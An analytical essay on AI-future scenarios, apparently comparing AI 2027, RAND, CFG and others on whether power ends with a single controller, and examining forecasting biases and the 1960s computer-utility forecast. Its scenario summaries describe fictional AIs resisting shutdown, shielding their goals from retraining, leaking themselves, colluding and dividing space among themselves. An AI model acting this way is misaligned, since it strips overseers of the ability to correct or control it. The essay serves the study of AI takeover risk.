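In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to close the AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president, controls its AI systems. OpenBrain loses its technical lead because its new, safer models are weaker at first, but it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

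The American and Chinese AIs make a deal in this ending too. The American AI gets most of the resources in space, the Chinese AI gets the rest and betrays its government, and another Consensus-1 enforces the terms. After a bloodless coup in China in 2030, countries join a world government that *AI 2027* describes as having "United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control". The story leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to democratic institutions or uses the AI to stay in power.

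In an online post about the team's later work, Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. This makes the slowdown ending sound worse than it is, since the committee might still give up its power. Even then, one government would dominate the Earth.

The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on the same fast takeoff, so they are not independent forecasts. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. According to a note in *AI 2027*, the second ending was harder to write because the team had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and this may have made the steps more realistic.

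### A closer race

By early 2026, the premise of one dominant company looked doubtful. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for the lead. In its scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind before it steals a model.

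The number of American developers shrinks quickly. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October 2027 because both companies fear that OpenBrain is reckless. The government concludes that Agent-4 is probably hostile and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In November, the government has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. This leaves the United States with one main developer, Elaris, whose model, Elara-3, is loyal to its makers.

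Meanwhile, Agent-4 spreads. Before the shutdown, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which forms an alliance with DeepCent's own AI. It later leaks itself onto the internet, so that any government with enough computers can run it. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, decline American inspections and start using it. This creates few new independent powers, because Agent-4 has learned to protect its goals from retraining and its copies keep working toward the same ends no matter who owns the machines. Grace's test from her reading group, whether copies of a system act as a unit, matters more here than the number of countries that run it.

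In late November, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate a 10% chance of taking over the world. They expect that chance to disappear once Elara-3 outgrows them, so in December, after failing to provoke a wider war, they offer to negotiate. They would probably lose a war, but they could kill a great many people first, and Elara-3 cares about that. The three AIs agree to divide space. The Chinese AI gets 50%, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25% each, with Elara-3 managing its share for the United States and its allies.

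To enforce the deal, they design their own version of Consensus-1. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes almost a year. Until then, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and send inspectors to watch the rest. The public learns only of an arms control treaty. In later decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow authoritarian governments, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

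Under the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the situation in December would count as multipolar, because no AI can defeat the others. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein left bargaining out of their basic model, and in this story bargaining produces the single enforcer. A short lag may therefore prevent a conquest without preventing a singleton. However, the story doesn't isolate the effect of the lag, because it also makes other changes. Agent-4 resists being shut down, alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is slightly easier, the American government is more competent, and AI persuasion plays a larger role.

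The main author was surprised by how closely the result resembled the slowdown ending. He had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He says he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and does not know whether the resemblance reflects a lack of imagination or something true about the world. He also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and says he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar upheavals often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything".

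### Classifying a world with one enforcer and three owners

The follow-up's ending could be classified as either unipolar or multipolar. Three AIs with different goals survive and none has subdued the others, so the outcome is not unipolar if that means only one superintelligent AI exists. Treating the shares of space as market shares gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750, equivalent to about 2.7 equal owners.

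Under Bostrom's definition, however, Consensus-1 counts as a singleton even if it leaves the three AIs free to pursue their own goals, because it enforces the deal against all of them and allocates most of the universe.

The world government is a weaker candidate for the highest authority. It rules the Earth, but if the deal works as intended, it cannot take back the three-quarters of space that belongs to the other AIs.

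In early 2028, the world is still multipolar because the treaty depends on inspectors and switched-off data centres, and any side could break it and prepare for war. The world becomes a singleton only when Consensus-1 runs on enough chips to defeat anyone who cheats. Even then, the three AIs are not completely sure that they have built their agreement into its goals.

The most accurate label is a singleton created by agreement, which also fits both endings of *AI 2027*, where the last step is again a deal between AIs. In the race ending, the two AIs merge their interests and people lose everything. In the slowdown ending, the United States gets most of what it wants, but a hostile Chinese AI keeps part of space. None of the three stories ends with one company's AI defeating all the others, though many readers probably imagine this when they hear that a single actor takes control.

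### RAND's eight futures

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Its scenarios combine two ways AGI might be developed, with one actor leading or several racing closely, and four possible results: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

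The grid therefore produces four scenarios with centralized development and four without. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, and say that they are not predictions. They revised the scenarios based on interviews with 26 experts.

Centralized development does not always lead to central control either. In "The New '90s", the US government directly controls the most advanced AI, and other countries are more than a year behind. Pavel and colleagues compare this to the American position after the Cold War. The United States was then by far the strongest country, but it was not a singleton because it could not disarm Russia or tax China. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains influence across Africa, Latin America and the Middle East while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. China becomes the leading power, but the United States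 still governs itself. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", an American lead frightens China into threatening Taiwan or starting a war, and nobody gains control of the world.

"The AGI Coup" comes closest to a singleton. A few companies race to build AGI and deploy it before they can control it. The AIs then collude, become too important to switch off, and form the dominant power in world politics. RAND classes this as a one-actor scenario, although several companies build the systems. The AIs are a single actor only if they remain united. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the coup would require collusion on a greater scale than researchers have demonstrated, and they do not try to explain how it would happen.

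The four decentralized scenarios show which assumptions keep power divided:

- In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", AGI helps defenders as much as attackers, so a lead does not upset the military balance. The United States and its allies pull ahead, partly by restricting chip exports, but China and Russia still have AGI of their own.
- In "Cold War 2", AGI is too expensive for most countries, but China can match the United States.
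- In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap, and leaks and open releases spread it to companies, criminals and political radicals. Governments lose power to all of them.
- In "The Corked Bottle", a serious accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI. The United States and China both sign it and both cheat.

"The New '90s" makes the opposite assumption about defence, that AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. This gives the US government a reason to take control and stop the technology from spreading. Pavel and colleagues warn that their two axes are not fully independent, since governments can change how centralized development is, for example through export controls. Policy therefore partly determines how many leaders there are at the start of a scenario.

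*AI National Security Scenarios* took a similarly broad approach. The Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held the exercise in spring 2025. The dangers it identified include both global tyranny and war between AI superpowers.

### Futures dominated by a few companies, or by nobody

CFG's *The future of AI* also uses two axes: the speed of progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. CFG plots five scenarios on a chart, in positions it calls approximate, and gives each scenario two endings. The count includes four of the ten endings, two from "Plateau" and two from "Big AI".

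In "Plateau", AI developers run short of good training data, and progress slows. In one ending, "A bright winter", AI is useful and cheap, and almost anyone can run it. The other, "Decentralised mayhem", begins with a breakthrough by a company called FrontierAI. Competitors hire away its researchers, and four months later another company releases a similarly capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Hackers remove its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, local governments and delivery networks. No one gains control, but small firms now have to buy protection from the companies with the best closed models, and governments ban the open release of very large models. The spread of capable AI thus gives a few sellers more business and more political support.

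In "Big AI", power concentrates from the start. After a series of crises over deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), the United States moves to restrict open models, and a few companies come to dominate. In one ending, "The agent economy", AI workers bring growth but leave human workers worse off. In another, "Silicon blackmail", a handful of companies become so powerful that governments cannot challenge them. States would lose their independence, but there would be no singleton unless the companies acted together. If they kept competing, the world would be multipolar, with companies in place of great powers.

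CFG developed its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, starting from 25 factors that might shape AI. It received informal feedback from other groups, including the *AI 2027* team, so its work is not entirely independent of the AI Futures Project's.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 by the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, describes another eight futures, but they do not belong in the count because they are conditions rather than endings. They combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. A world with superintelligence and breakthroughs that are hard to copy is the most favourable to a single winner, but these answers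 alone do not determine who would win, or whether anyone would.

### The AI Futures Project's recommended future

*AI 2040* (2026) describes a future that the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, would prefer. Under its Plan A, the joint American and Chinese regime mentioned earlier, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Several companies in several countries would advance slowly under a verified agreement. Rodriguez and Cox add that the plan is meant to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

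The team calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't count as an expected ending. But it shows that the team thinks power could be less concentrated if takeoff is slow enough. Slowing down requires the two strongest states to cooperate closely, and the agency that enforces their agreement could itself become hard to resist. Whether Plan A stays multipolar depends on whether either government could leave the agreement.

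### Accounts without a single controller

In some of the best-known accounts of AI disaster, no single actor ends up in control. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two. In the slower one, people use AI to pursue easily measured goals, such as lowering reported crime instead of making people safer. The systems become so good at improving the measurements that people can no longer steer society toward what they really want. In the faster one, many AI systems seek influence while behaving well, until a shock such as a war sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover.

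The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a more economic scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies automate their management because automated companies outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Stopping one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

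*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), extends this reasoning to governments and culture. States have had to pay some attention to citizens because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this work, states have less reason to pay attention, and people may lose influence gradually, without a coup or rogue AI.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of specialized agents that hand tasks to one another, rather than in a single AI. This scenario leaves open who ends up with power. A network with thousands of owners could remain multipolar, or its agents could start to act as a unit.

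In most of these accounts, people are not in charge even when there is no single ruler. In Critch's scenario, for example, the companies are rivals, but people still die. Showing that control by a single actor is unlikely therefore does not show that the future is safe.

### The count

The table starts with the AI Futures Project's three endings, followed by RAND's eight and CFG's four.

| Ending | Leaders at the start | Who controls the end | What narrows control |
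|---|---|---|---|
| Race | One company, rivals 3–9 months behind | One AI | An AI captures its developer, then makes a deal with its Chinese rival |
| Slowdown | One company, rivals 3–9 months behind | A US-run world government and an enforcement AI | Forced sale of computing power, then a deal between two AIs |
| Follow-up | Three US companies one month apart | An enforcement AI above three others | Mergers, then a deal between three AIs |
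| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The US and its allies, with weaker rivals | Limits on chip exports |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China | The US and China | The cost of AGI keeps others out |
| The Wild Frontier | Many | Nobody | Control never narrows |
| The Corked Bottle | The US and China | The US and China | A treaty after an accident |
| The New '90s | The US | The US, as dominant state | Government control and lack of chips elsewhere |
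| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China, as leading state | AGI favours authoritarian rule |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | A coalition of AIs | Collusion between AIs |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US | Nobody | Conflict stops development |
| A bright winter | Several companies | Nobody | Control never narrows |
| Decentralised mayhem | Several companies | Nobody | Late bans on open models |
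| The agent economy | A few companies | A few companies | Limits on open models |
| Silicon blackmail | A few companies | A few companies, beyond the reach of governments | Limits on open models |

Four of the 15 endings (27%) have a single authority, if the AIs in "The AGI Coup" count as one. Two more have a dominant state that falls short of being a single authority, which brings the total to six (40%). The other nine have several powers or none. No ending has one company or AI system defeat all its rivals and rule alone.

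The result depends heavily on who wrote the scenarios. All three of the AI Futures Project's endings have a single authority, compared with one of the other twelve. Those three share authors, a fast takeoff and the Consensus-1 plot device, so they are closer to one observation than to three. They are also the only scenarios in the table that their writers present as attempts at prediction. RAND and CFG chose their scenarios to cover a range of futures, so the totals are weak evidence of what either organization expects.

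The charge of overprediction therefore fits one influential team better than scenario writers in general. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people, including US Vice President Vance, have read *AI 2027*. Readers who often see it retold could easily conclude that most scenarios end the same way.

The share of endings with a single authority depends on which scenarios are counted. Including the six CFG endings outside the table could put it anywhere from 4 of 21 (19%) to 10 of 21 (48%). Adding one ending each for Christiano, Critch, Kulveit and DeepMind to the original sample would lower the original share to 4 of 19 (21%), but it would also bias the count, because these four are known for describing futures without a single controller. The sample also leaves out novels, company forecasts and most work written outside North America and Europe.

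### Probabilities that people have given

The writers give no probability for any of the 15 endings. The 10% chance of takeover in the follow-up is an estimate that fictional AIs make before they decide to negotiate.

No published survey, forecasting panel or prediction market appears to directly estimate how likely a unipolar outcome is. Large surveys of AI researchers have concentrated on when AI will reach various abilities. Pavel and colleagues cite one that gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but that estimate doesn't indicate how many actors will own the machines.

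The closest attempt is a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published in 2021. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely various causes were. One option was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and others included war, deliberate misuse and Christiano's two failures. The researchers disagreed widely about which was most likely. Their answers don't give a probability of single control, because they leave out every future in which a world authority causes no such catastrophe and don't measure how likely the catastrophe is.

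In RAND's interviews, Pavel and colleagues asked 26 experts which of several early scenarios seemed most likely. One option was that "one country or a coalition of countries" would seize control of AGI, so an expert who expected the United States to rule alone and one who expected a loose alliance of democracies could both have chosen it. A usable question would need to separate these outcomes, set a date, and specify whether a singleton created by treaty counts.

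## Why scenario writers may favour a single controller

If well-known AI scenarios keep ending with one authority in control, the writers may have good evidence for that outcome, or they may simply find it worth writing about. They may also be biased. Critics could suggest at least five sources of bias: detail makes a story more convincing, plots work better with few characters, writers project today's economics into the future, they learned from the same thinkers, and readers share striking endings. Psychologists have tested the effect of detail in experiments. The evidence for the other four is thinner and comes mostly from the *AI 2027* team's comments on its own work.

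### Detail makes a story feel likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. Judging the longer version to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters commit it.

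Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that same suspension of relations. Students in a parallel study answered similar questions about a flood.

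| Event in 1983 | Average estimate alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of relations (with an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (with a dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America (with a California earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, though it could only lower the true probability. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people read about a cause, they consider how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening.

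In the forecasters' defence, each saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a danger the first had overlooked. Even so, the two averages cannot both be right. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that such errors can disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as the behavioural economist Jason Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A reader can try this by imagining 100 futures, counting how many contain an AI takeover, and then counting how many of those contain the particular theft, vote and treaty in the story.

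The four premises behind Bostrom's argument, at 70% each, gave a 24% chance of a singleton. If a story needs a fifth step, such as the failure of every attempt at sabotage, and that step also has a 70% chance when the others hold, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The whole story probably won't happen, even though each step is more likely than not. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

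The other 83% is split among the five steps at which the story could fail, with 30% at the first, 21% at the second, 15% at the third, 10% at the fourth and 7% at the fifth. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This could bias writers toward a single controller, because a takeover requires a plan to succeed, while a leak, a quarrel or a slow factory could each make it fail.

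That last step is conjecture, since no published experiment appears to have tested it on AI scenarios. A detailed story about ten rival powers would also gain credibility from its details. The Istanbul results are therefore a good reason to distrust any detailed scenario, but only weaker evidence that writers favour endings with a single controller.

### Marcus's criticism of AI 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, makes a similar complaint about AI 2027, the best-known example. He calls it a work of fiction that uses narrative techniques in place of forecasting. In his view, it describes one nightmare vividly without estimating how likely the alternatives were. He also describes the plot as a "house of improbable longshots", in which a delay at any step pushes back everything after it.

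Marcus supposes that the darker ending needs eight conditions, gives each a 5% chance and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. But the steps of a story usually depend on one another. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%. That is still small, but it is roughly 100 million times his figure. Both figures also cover only one particular story, rather than all the futures in which one actor takes control.

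In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the authors reply to a different part of the criticism, that their date was too early. They say that 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be years later than a mode. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, 2030 8%, and later or never 47%, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, the year the cumulative chance passes 50%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, when the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

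This is a fair defence of the date, as long as readers know which kind of forecast they are reading. It does not show that control by one actor was the most likely outcome. The team has since estimated the odds of some alternatives. For *AI 2040*, Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports a 3% to 15% chance for the recommended plan and 25% to 50% for a race at full speed. These estimates cover what governments and companies will do, but a race could still end with one winner or several.

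### Few characters and today's leaders

A writer who adds an actor to a scenario has to work out how it interacts with all the others. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents software that generates scenarios automatically, tested on possible wars among six countries. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair can be at war or at peace, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. A typical scenario workshop writes three to five stories, so human writers have a practical reason to include few actors.

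The host of AXRP asked Lifland whether *AI 2027* had one dominant company because that made the story easier to follow. Lifland replied that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, and that they had assumed by default that it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the number of leaders would have affected the whole story. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* gives a similar reason for the date, which the team kept partly because it would be "annoying to change".

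An online essay, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, objected that several real companies were close together and that researchers who change jobs carry ideas between them. One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team's tabletop exercises did keep the companies separate, and that the race had turned out closer than expected. The author still thought that in a few years one company would probably regain a lead of a couple of months, through regression to the mean. This reasoning holds only if a lead of that size is normal in the industry.

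These admissions are good evidence that old assumptions can survive in a finished scenario because rewriting is hard. But they explain why the scenario has a single leading company better than they explain why it ends with a single authority, since the same team's story with three close American rivals also ended with one enforcer.

Writers may also project economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit as a plant, machine or firm grows, into the future. If only the biggest company can afford the next model, a writer may extend the trend until only one company is left. Lifland's account offers some support, since he attributes OpenAI's early lead mostly to a head start in using more computing power. He thinks the team could have foreseen a closer race if it had guessed that computing power would not stay so concentrated. But this is one team's mistake about one company, and a writer who extended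 present trends from a close race would predict several winners.

### Shared ideas and popular stories

Many scenario writers have read the same books. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea of unstoppable machine intelligence from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, through later futurists to Bostrom. It argues that such stories narrow the range of policies people consider, and that those who fear extinction push for centralized control. The study closely analyses only one text from each of three schools of thought, so it cannot show how common this influence is or whether it distorts anyone's probability estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, also finds that AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines,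 and recommends bringing in historians of technology, economists and others.

There is some direct evidence that social influence affects forecasts, though it concerns when AI will arrive rather than who will win. In the AI Futures Project's record of its forecasts, Lifland says his median moved in 2024 from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

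People attached to one theory can also be slow to abandon it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts who rely on one big idea with experts who draw on many. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that after a surprise, the first group changed its estimates by only 19% of the amount it should have, and the second by 59%. At these rates, if evidence called for a 20-point drop in the chance of a singleton, the first group would lower its estimate by about 4 points and the second by about 12. But AI writers with a shared background do disagree and change their minds. Christiano and Critch wrote two of the best-known disaster scenarios without a single ruler, and Lifland now expects a close race.

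Readers could create a bias even if no writer has one. Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios end with a single controller, and readers share half of those but only a tenth of the rest. They will then share 10 scenarios with a single controller and 8 without, so most of the scenarios people hear about will have a single controller.

Nobody seems to have measured whether readers behave this way. Lifland says that *AI 2027* received much more attention than the team expected, and that Alexander's lively rewriting probably contributed a lot to its success. The team also invited alternative scenarios, but Lifland found them less exciting than he had hoped. This fits the theory that striking stories spread, but many readers focused on the year 2027, not on the number of winners. The authors' reputations may also have drawn attention to the scenario.

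### Several routes to the same ending

A writer can accept that every detailed takeover story is unlikely and still think a takeover of some kind is fairly likely. Suppose the five-step route has a 17% chance, a state has a 10% chance of outgrowing all its rivals, and a treaty has a 10% chance of creating a single authority. If no two of these can happen together, their probabilities add up to 37%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.83 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33%.

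Completely refuting the five-step route would lower this second figure only to 19%. Marcus's multiplication therefore doesn't settle whether forecasters overpredict control by one actor. To show that they do, a critic would have to consider all the routes together.

The accuracy of the sum depends on which routes are listed and how much they overlap. If the two smaller routes could succeed only in futures where the five-step route also succeeds, the total would still be 17%. Routes that all depend on a fast takeoff would overlap to some degree, while a treaty that stops the race would rarely occur in the same future as one actor winning it. A fair comparison also has to add up the many ways multipolar futures can come about.

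### Likelihood and importance

Writers may also choose a subject because it is dangerous. Suppose one outcome has a 5% chance and would do 100 units of harm, while another has a 60% chance and would do 2. The expected harm is 5 units from the first and 1.2 from the second. If preparing for either takes the same resources and works equally well, the planner should start with the first, even though the second is twelve times as likely.

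Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as possibilities to prepare for, even if they seem improbable. Defence planners prepare in this way for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11, 2001. Businesses do the same. In the early 1970s, the oil company Shell wrote scenarios that included producer countries restricting supply, and its leaders did not need to agree that this was likely. As Abdelwahed and colleagues note, they had already thought through such a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

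Other researchers use scenarios without trying to predict anything. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers and identifies five main purposes for scenarios, which include anticipating threats and provoking ethical reflection but not estimating probabilities.

Scenario writers may also consider a future more important if it would leave people less time to respond. Lifland thinks slower takeoffs are plausible, and gives about a one in five chance that AI will take more than ten years to go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. But he finds these futures harder to analyse, and less pressing because people could deal with them later. A team that thinks this way will write mostly about fast takeoffs, where a single winner is easier to imagine, even if it gives slow ones a substantial chance.

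This defence has limits. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* warns that focusing on impact instead of probability avoids some errors but still allows many biases. Severity is also a better reason to write about disasters in general than about single controllers, since rival companies cause the disaster in Critch's story.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can succeed by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose that one actor would have a 40% chance of taking control if nobody did anything, and that a widely read scenario persuades governments to take precautions that halve the risk. If power then stays divided, this does not show that 40% was too high, and counting the scenario as a failed forecast would penalize the writer for a useful warning.

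The same argument could excuse almost any failed prediction, so writers who issue a warning should say what they expect both with and without a response. Sarma and colleagues recommend such forecasts, which show how outcomes change under different policies. *AI 2040* does this for dates, giving the expected arrival of superintelligence with and without its plan.

Marcus supports the aim of getting people to act, but worries that warnings may speed up the race that *AI 2027* warns about. He argues that stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money, and that stories about conflict between the United States and China strengthen hawks in both countries. Lifland thinks the scenario did some good, partly by giving newcomers to AI safety a clearer picture of the danger. Neither measured its effect on companies or governments.

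### How to tell bias from a choice of subject

Writing mostly about takeovers is only a choice of subject, like RAND's decision to select scenarios for their impact. It becomes a bias if the number of takeover stories leads writers or readers to think a takeover is more likely.

The simplest check is to compare a writer's overall probability with the probabilities of the steps behind it. If a writer gives five necessary steps a 70% chance each and names no other route, the steps multiply to about 17%, so an overall estimate of 50% for single control is 33 points too high.

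Researchers could also repeat the Istanbul experiment with questions about AI. One group would estimate the chance that a single authority will rule the world by 2040. Another would estimate the chance that an AI model will be stolen, two AIs will make a treaty, and a single authority will then rule the world by 2040. A higher average in the second group would reveal the conjunction fallacy. To test whether the fallacy favours single control, two more groups would have to estimate the chance of a multipolar ending, one with equally detailed causes and one without. If detail raised both kinds of estimate equally, it would not explain a lean toward one controller.

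Another sign of bias would be an estimate that stays the same after the reasons for it have weakened. The AI Futures Project now expects a closer race than the one in *AI 2027*, so it could check its own estimate for this. It would have to publish the probability it gives to single control under each assumption about the race.

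## The computer utility forecast of the 1960s

Forecasters have expected computing to concentrate before. In the 1960s, many computer scientists and executives thought that companies would sell computing much as they sold electricity, an arrangement called a computer utility. Customers would use large central machines over telephone lines instead of owning computers. By the early 1990s, networks of small computers were replacing large ones even in corporate data centres.

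The record of these forecasts tests two expectations: that a few large plants would produce the computing and that a few companies would sell it. It has no direct bearing on the stronger expectation of a singleton, because none of these forecasters expected the utility's owner to rule the world.

### How time-sharing worked

The computer utility depended on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at the same time. Because a computer works faster than people type and think, it can run one user's program briefly, move on to the next user's, and return to the first before that user notices the gap. If 30 people each get turns of a tenth of a second, everyone gets a turn every three seconds.

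The technique dates from the early 1950s, and the American air defence system SAGE used it. The systems of the 1960s were new because their users could work on unrelated tasks. *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) describes the system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had about 180 typewriter terminals in offices, laboratories and homes. Each of its two computers could serve up to 30 people at once and usually answered small requests within a few seconds.

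Sharing made expensive computers affordable. According to *Time* magazine, a company normally paid $13,000 a month to rent its own computer. General Electric (GE) offered 25 hours a month on a large shared machine for $350.

Sharing also let people use one another's work. Ordinary users, rather than the programmers who maintained MIT's system, wrote the programs behind more than half of its roughly 100 standard commands. Fano found this surprising because people in the computer field seldom used anyone else's programs. A central machine could therefore attract users even if it did not compute more cheaply.

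### What the forecasters said

The computer scientist John McCarthy said in a 1961 speech at MIT that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility," with subscribers paying only for the capacity they used (quoted in *The Cloud Imperative*, MIT Technology Review, 2011). He thought this could become the basis of an important industry, but he gave no date and did not say how many companies would be in it.

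*The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), an article in *The Atlantic*, was the first detailed discussion of ownership. Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, asked whether there would be one national company, like the telephone company AT&T, or many local ones, like the electricity suppliers. He saw two reasons to expect few companies. Computing cannot be stored, so a supplier must own enough equipment for the busiest hour. A supplier would also need a huge program to run the service, and several companies writing such programs would duplicate one another's work. These costs might favour a regulated monopoly. If private companies ran the industry instead, it would probably be "dominated by one or two firms of giant proportions".

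Two more forecasts followed in 1966. In *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill described online computing that would seem unlimited to its users, according to History of Information's summary. Parkhill considered public, private, government and community ownership. Manley Irwin, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote that data centres were expected to sell computing power to the general public within ten years. He compared this with the distribution of electricity, in a passage quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*.

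Fano, who led MIT's time-sharing project, thought that public networks of powerful computers were technically possible within a decade. He left open whether they would be monopolies. A new competitor could use the existing telephone network instead of laying its own lines. But customers would want to reach their banks, shops and business partners through the system, which could draw everyone to the same company. Fano proposed connecting the companies' systems, just as banks accept one another's cheques.

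By 1970, McCarthy held a firmer view. He argued in a conference paper that time-sharing was "not a natural monopoly" (McCarthy, 1972). A natural monopoly is an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. He argued that communication was cheap enough for companies to compete across the United States. He worried more that one company might own essential programs or files that its competitors could not use.

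The boldest forecasts came from businesses and the press. In 1969, GE expected that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own power plant. *Time* reported that experts expected time-sharing to make up at least half of a $5 billion computer business by 1970. *Business Week* predicted that the time-sharing market would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years, which would have required growth of about 163% a year.

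Most of these forecasters expected large shared machines, but they disagreed about how many companies would own them. Many more of them therefore predicted centralized production than predicted a monopoly. GE also had an obvious interest in persuading customers not to buy their own computers.

### Why the largest machine seemed certain to win

The economic case for sharing computers rested on Grosch's law, named after the computer scientist Herbert Grosch. In 1953 he compared a desk calculator, on which each multiplication cost about four cents, with a large computer that could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. The computer was 100 times cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* quotes his rule that to calculate ten times as cheaply, a machine must be a hundred times as fast.

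The rule follows if a computer's power rises with the square of its cost:

power = k × cost²

Here k is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. Solving for cost gives

cost = √(power ÷ k)

A machine with 100 times the power therefore costs 10 times as much (√100), so each calculation costs a tenth as much.

If 100 firms each rented a small computer for $1,000 a month, they would pay $100,000 in total. One machine with the same total power would rent for $10,000, so sharing it would save them 90%, before counting the costs of sharing. A machine shared by 10,000 firms would cut the rent per firm by another 90%. As long as the rule held, sharing a larger machine among more firms would always lower the rent per firm.

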